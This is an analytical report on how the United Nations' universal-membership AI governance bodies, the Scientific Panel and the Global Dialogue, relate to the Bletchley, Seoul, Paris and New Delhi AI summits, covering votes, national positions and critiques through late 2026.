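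The evidence for Paris is just as thin. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), UNRIC's preview of the summit, said that Guterres would attend with Melissa Fleming, the head of UN communications, and "other experts and senior UN officials". Gill was a senior UN official, so the phrase could include him, but it doesn't confirm that he attended. The UN's account of Guterres's trip does not mention Gill.

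One of the events around the summit was the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, held on 6 and 7 February at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. The OECD advertised four speakers: its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, and the Nobel laureates Maria Ressa, Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton. Gill was not one of the four, but the conference had other speakers.

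There is no known speech by Gill at either summit, and no known record that he attended. He may still have been there, because an envoy travelling with the Secretary-General, or sitting behind a "United Nations" nameplate at a ministers' meeting, could easily go unmentioned in public records. He was more visible at the fourth summit, in India. On 17 February 2026, New Kerala's *UN Envoy* quoted him from New Delhi calling it "a tremendous opportunity to have a more inclusive conversation about governing AI". He also spoke about the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, both of which the UN had by then decided to set up.

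## Did the United Nations offer universal membership as a rival to the summits or as a complement?

UN officials have used "universal" in two senses. At Bletchley, Guterres called the Advisory Body "truly universal" because its experts came from every region. In "universal membership", the word means that every state has a seat. The UN first offered this in a forum on AI governance when it opened the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026.

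The second sense sets the UN apart. Any host can assemble a varied group of experts, as the UK did when it recruited advisers from 30 countries for the International AI Safety Report. It is much harder for a single host to offer every government a seat, and Sunak did not try to do so at Bletchley, where he wanted the leading AI powers to attend.

### The Advisory Body's case for a seat for everyone

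The fullest argument for universal membership is in the Advisory Body's final report, which the United Nations published in September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit. The Body called the report a "majority consensus", so individual members may not have agreed with every point.

The Body argued that AI affects everyone, so in fairness more of those affected should have a meaningful say in how to govern it. It also thought that limited membership had narrowed the agendas, leaving out subjects such as access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict.

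To measure the problem, the Body took seven international initiatives from outside the UN and counted the countries that had endorsed each. The seven were:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
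- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministers' text (2024)

The sample covers both summits held by then but leaves out the Seoul leaders' declaration. Seven countries were party to all seven initiatives in the sample, and 118 were party to none.

The first of these figures means very little, because one of the seven texts belongs to the G7 and the seven countries party to all of them are the G7's members. The figure of 118 countries that had joined none is more informative. It includes 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. All 29 countries in the group made up of Western Europe and its allies had joined at least one.

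Not all of the 118 countries had been shut out. The Body acknowledged in a footnote that outsiders can sign up to some of these initiatives, including the OECD's principles, so some of the absent countries may never have tried. The count also predates the Paris summit. The 57 UN members that signed in Paris plainly weren't all newcomers, but even if they had been, at least 61 countries would still have joined none of the initiatives.

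The Body also argued that universal rules would work better. Rules that leave gaps invite a "race to the bottom", in which countries compete by lowering their standards on safety or rights. Selective groups could therefore undermine their own goals, such as worldwide safety or compatible regulation.

How far this is true depends on the rule. According to the Scientific Panel's first report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agreement between those two governments on testing the most powerful models would cover most of what matters, whatever the other 191 did. The Body noted that the most advanced systems were getting more expensive to build while the cost of any given system was falling. The rising cost keeps the frontier in a few hands, but the falling cost means that many more countries can soon afford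 what only a few could build before. A small group can probably govern the newest models for a while, but it can't do so for long without the others. (It also has to be the right small group. China was not part of the testing agreement at Bletchley.)

Still, the Body did not ask for an end to the summits. It found selectivity "understandable at an early stage", while governments were still experimenting. It credited existing initiatives with "meaningful gains" and accepted that the UN need not do everything itself. It wanted the proposed scientific panel to work with the report the UK had commissioned and build on it. But it also thought that global representation would become more important as AI governance matured. On that view, the summits and the UN complement each other at first, but the selective forums must later admit more countries or cede their role.

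### The case for dividing the work

A few weeks earlier, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) had explained why one universal process would struggle. The paper grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's Martin School held in July 2024. It deals only with scientific reports, but much of its reasoning also applies to political meetings.

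They saw a trade-off between acceptance and speed. Governments are more likely to act on a report they helped to write, but their involvement slows the work and can weaken the findings. The extreme case is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A full cycle takes five to seven years, which is too slow for a field that changes as fast as AI.

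Broad membership also makes it harder to agree on what a report should cover. A report confined to the dangers of advanced AI would frustrate the many countries more worried about missing out on the technology. Including benefits and everyday uses would create more room for disagreement, and countries such as the UK and the United States might object that this diluted the focus on risks.

Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with member states deeply involved. Independent scientists, hosted by another organisation, would write a narrow one on advanced AI at least once a year. The researchers considered the OECD, the network of national AI safety institutes and the International Science Council as hosts, and found none of them ideal. The two processes could share advisers or exchange observers, but neither should have to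 wait for the other.

Pouget and colleagues admired what the UK-led report had achieved in a short time, but they called the process "not wholly inclusive". Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the UK had set the procedures by itself and given the chair full editorial control. Although the paper argued for two reports, it conceded that if the world could have only one, the UN was probably the best place for it.

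### What the member states agreed to

The *Global Digital Compact*, which UN member states adopted on 22 September 2024, combines the two positions in its section on AI. Governments recognised the need for "full and equal representation of all countries" in governing AI, which means universal membership. They also promised to work in ways that "complement" other international, regional and national efforts, and they gave the UN "an important role" without claiming that it should be the central one. The section does not mention the AI summits.

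After eleven months of further work, the General Assembly adopted the rules without a vote on 26 August 2025, as resolution 79/325. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue together and limited both to non-military AI, which excluded one of the subjects the Advisory Body thought the smaller groups had neglected.

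The Global Dialogue is the part open to every state. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and companies, researchers and campaign groups take part too. The Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year, at which governments could also share reports of serious AI incidents, but the resolution contains neither provision. It asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and invites donors to pay for travel from developing countries.

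The Dialogue does not negotiate rules either. It produces summaries by its two co-chairs, according to *UN AI Governance*, an explainer from the digital rights group Global Partners Digital. In 2027 the co-chairs will go a little further and consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. The first three summits also ended in non-binding texts, so Geneva was not much weaker in that respect, although a summit declaration names the governments that accept it.

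The Scientific Panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from the same country or organisation. They write one summary report a year, which must not prescribe policy. The Panel is universal mainly in the sense that the Advisory Body was, though governments have more control over who sits on it because the General Assembly appoints the members after the Secretary-General proposes them. The resolution excludes UN employees, so Gill, who had sat on the Advisory Body, could not join.

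The Panel's design is close to the one Pouget and colleagues had advised against. They feared that a UN panel run by scientists would weaken the content on risk without gaining the political acceptance that comes from involving states in the writing. Under the resolution, the co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and listen to its views, but governments do not approve the text. The UN gave up some of the advantage of its membership in exchange for speed. The Panel presented its first report less than five months after its appointment.

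### The vote on the Scientific Panel

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the 40 places. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and Gill's own office. Gill presented the names to journalists with Guterres. Asked to find agreement in such a divided organisation, he pointed out that scientists had worked together even during the Cold War, Lennon reported in *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres*.

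The General Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN (2026). She wanted the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The charge of regulation is hard to reconcile with the Panel's role, since it is not allowed to recommend policy. Her broader objection, that AI is outside the UN's remit, would apply to any UN body on AI. The American position had also changed since August 2025, when the United States let the resolution creating both bodies pass without a vote,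 though it demanded a vote that same morning on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, who, it said, managed a leading state-owned bank. The UK and the EU welcomed the Panel and emphasized its independence. The British representative, whose government had given the chairman of its own report the final word, asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

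That chairman was Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the Scientific Panel with the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. Pouget and colleagues had suggested sharing advisers or staff between the two reports, and sharing a chair goes further. It makes needless contradictions less likely, but it also gives one person a leading role in both reports, when governments might have used each to check the other.

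The Panel's independence remains in dispute. On 8 July 2026, days after its preliminary report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the report "does not establish its independence". Dignum had served on the Advisory Body, which first recommended such a panel, so the criticism did not reflect hostility to the UN's involvement as such. The Panel's members have to declare financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but they depend on the UN for their secretariat.

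### The UN in New Delhi

The India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series, opened in New Delhi four days after the vote. Guterres still attended as a guest, and he thanked Prime Minister Narendra Modi for his "kind invitation". In his speech on 19 February, *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* (Guterres, 2026), he argued that neither "a handful of countries" nor a few billionaires should decide AI's future, and then presented the UN's two new bodies.

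Guterres's remark about a handful of countries could describe Bletchley or Seoul fairly well, but he made it while congratulating India on holding the first AI summit in the global South. Gill, who had welcomed the summit as a more inclusive conversation, said in UN India's *From disaster risk to food security, UN presses for people-centred AI* (2026) that meeting in the global South reflected efforts to broaden participation. Both men praised the summit for becoming more like the UN rather than treating it as competition.

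Gill was franker about the drawbacks in an interview published the following week, *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* (Cheney, 2026). He admitted that dozens of simultaneous forums meant fragmentation, and he proposed connecting them. He counted both the Scientific Panel and the Indian summit as bridges for developing countries. He described the new phase as "more of a member state-owned approach to AI governance" and hoped that more countries would take the lead on some part of it. On this account, a government that hosts a summit is doing what the UN wants if it brings in countries that would otherwise be left out.

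### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue's first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. El Salvador and Estonia provided the co-chairs. Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI.

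The consultations beforehand are the best evidence that the guest list affects the agenda. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, meaning the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most of the other groups put safety first, which was also the subject the governments at Bletchley had chosen. The responses support both the Advisory Body's complaint that selective forums neglected what most countries cared about and the worry of Pouget and colleagues that a universal forum would give less attention to the dangers of advanced AI.

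Safety was still one of the four themes in Geneva, and the Panel warned in its report that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind. Participants in a private discussion on 23 July, which Tanner and colleagues summarised without naming speakers, thought the UN report and the International AI Safety Report had begun to converge, with both covering job disruption and biological risks. That is reassuring about the science but less encouraging for the plan to divide the work, since the broad report and the narrow one now overlap a good deal.

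The same participants were mildly positive about the Dialogue. More than one called it the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape how the world governs AI. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see where it would lead, with a new Secretary-General on the way and relations between the great powers so poor. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, sent a senior adviser from the White House science office. Tanner and colleagues describe this as participation "at the working level". She spoke about AI adoption and economic growth, but did not rank high enough to commit her country to much.

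The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. The General Assembly decided that it should meet every year, but arranged only the 2026 session and a second, due in New York in May 2027. The Assembly is to consider whether the Dialogue continues after that when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. The summits have no charter, and have continued because a government has offered to host each one.

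By then the UN's forum had more obvious competitors than the summit series. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the year before. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories after its June meeting. Participants in the July discussion feared that the two together would push countries into Chinese and American camps. One suggested that the UN could best serve by coordinating existing institutions.

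### The split of November 2026

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, where every member state sits, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft would endorse the UN as a place for governments to discuss civilian AI and development. It also covers support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

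Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, stressed that the draft had passed despite Western opposition. The state outlet Sputnik interviewed him and titled its story *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Here one member state and its media, rather than UN officials, presented universal membership as a challenge to the West. Russia had not been invited to Bletchley or Seoul.

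The 57 votes against were objections to the draft, not to the Dialogue or the Panel. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the two bodies' existing mandates. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches.

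Still, the Assembly had created the two bodies without a vote, and fifteen months later its members could not agree on a text about supporting them. Zambia, one of the countries that universal membership is supposed to help, abstained on the grounds that developing countries had no secured funding to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.
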